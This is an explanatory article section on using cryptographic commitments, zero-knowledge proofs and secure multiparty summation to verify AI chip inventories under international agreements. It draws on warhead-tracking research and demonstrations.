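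In Perry and Zhukov's tests on a rented cloud computer, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and about 23 milliseconds to check. At that speed, a million movements of AI servers a year would keep about 70 such computers busy, a trivial cost for the chip industry. The rules could require that chips leaving one site arrive at another, and that a country's total stay below its limit.

Perry and Zhukov combine an American hash function with a Russian one because neither government trusts the other's choice. China has its own standard, SM3, which a US-China treaty could pair with an American function.

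The system is only as accurate as the databases behind it. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead records, since an error could mean a lost weapon and a second, fake database would be risky to run. A chip owner has less reason to be careful. Losing track of 1,500 H100s would be expensive for Tern, but less dangerous than losing a warhead. Tern could also use a separate spreadsheet to run a hidden hall with little danger of confusion.

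### Adding up totals that nobody discloses

Sometimes inspectors need only a total, such as the number of chips in a country. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private figures without learning anything about each other's figures beyond what the result implies. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) traces the idea to a puzzle by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth.

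*PBM-VFL* (2025) describes a method for machine learning that adds up private numbers by hiding them behind random numbers that cancel out. Of the three invented firms from the previous section, Heron has 42,000 H100s, Marl 25,000 and Tern 10,000. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a random number, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. Heron and Marl agree on 318,402, Heron and Tern on 157,933, and Marl and Tern on 604,275. If a result falls below zero, the firm adds a million.

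| Firm | Calculation | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 42,000 + 318,402 + 157,933 | 518,335 |
| Marl | 25,000 − 318,402 + 604,275 | 310,873 |
| Tern | 10,000 − 157,933 − 604,275 + 1,000,000 | 247,792 |

The three numbers add up to 1,077,000, and dropping the extra million leaves the correct total, 77,000. Whoever adds them up learns nothing else about any firm's holdings. The firms don't need a custodian, but if one of them drops out partway through, the random numbers no longer cancel and the total is meaningless. More elaborate versions can handle dropouts.

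The method can't stop Heron and Marl from subtracting their own figures from the published total to find Tern's. To prevent that, the calculation could report only whether the total was below a limit. Two rival states could use the same approach to learn that neither had exceeded its ceiling, without either learning how many chips the other's armed forces had.

The method also cannot verify the figures. If Tern entered 8,500 chips, the total would be 75,500 and nobody would know why. A commitment can partly solve this. Each firm would first commit to its inventory, then attach a zero-knowledge proof that the figure it enters is the sum of the entries in that inventory. Inspectors who opened entries at random would then check the same numbers that went into the total. But chips left out of the inventory would still be missing from the total.

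### Has any government tried it?

No two governments are publicly known to have exchanged an escrowed declaration, though the idea is not new. Perry and Zhukov note that in 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed using cryptographic commitments to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, and that a 2005 National Academies report described how states could use them for nuclear stockpiles.

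The closest thing to a trial was a demonstration on 13 December 2022, when a team from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed an early version of the passport system to 25 people, including officials from the White House and the State, Defense and Energy departments. The team used invented records for 25 American and 25 Russian warheads, according to Brown (2023), *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*. The team's only Russian contact was the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the two had not discussed cryptography.

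William Moon, who led the technical team, acknowledged that the system would track only declared warheads, but said a state could test its rival by asking about things it already knew from old intelligence, without revealing that it knew them. Suppose a rival secretly knows the location of 20 chip sites, and the declarer has left a random 10% of its sites off the list. Asking about those 20 would expose at least one omission 88% of the time. In practice the declarer would leave out the sites it thought hardest to find, so the real chance would be lower.

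The State Department paid for that demonstration and for a follow-up report (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024, *Nuclear Verification’s Holy Grail*). Sandia National Laboratories has built a separate prototype that lets inspectors evaluate encrypted data from a mock weapon without seeing the data, according to *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*. These projects show that the software can work, but not whether Russian or Chinese officials would accept it or how a government would behave when a rival asked it to open an awkward entry.

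Nobody appears to have escrowed an actual inventory of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements doesn't include an escrowed inventory, though seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations and four include cryptographic proof of how developers trained a model. Some proposals use cryptography to identify chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give every advanced chip a cryptographic identifier and record its owner, location and declared purpose in a central registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal to record chips' serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. These measures would make records harder to alter, but they wouldn't by themselves let an owner commit to its holdings while keeping them secret.

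Chip makers could use commitments too. If Nvidia committed now to its sales records for 2023 to 2026, it could not later alter them unnoticed, whether to protect a customer or to please a government. The code would not preserve the records, so Nvidia would also have to keep them.
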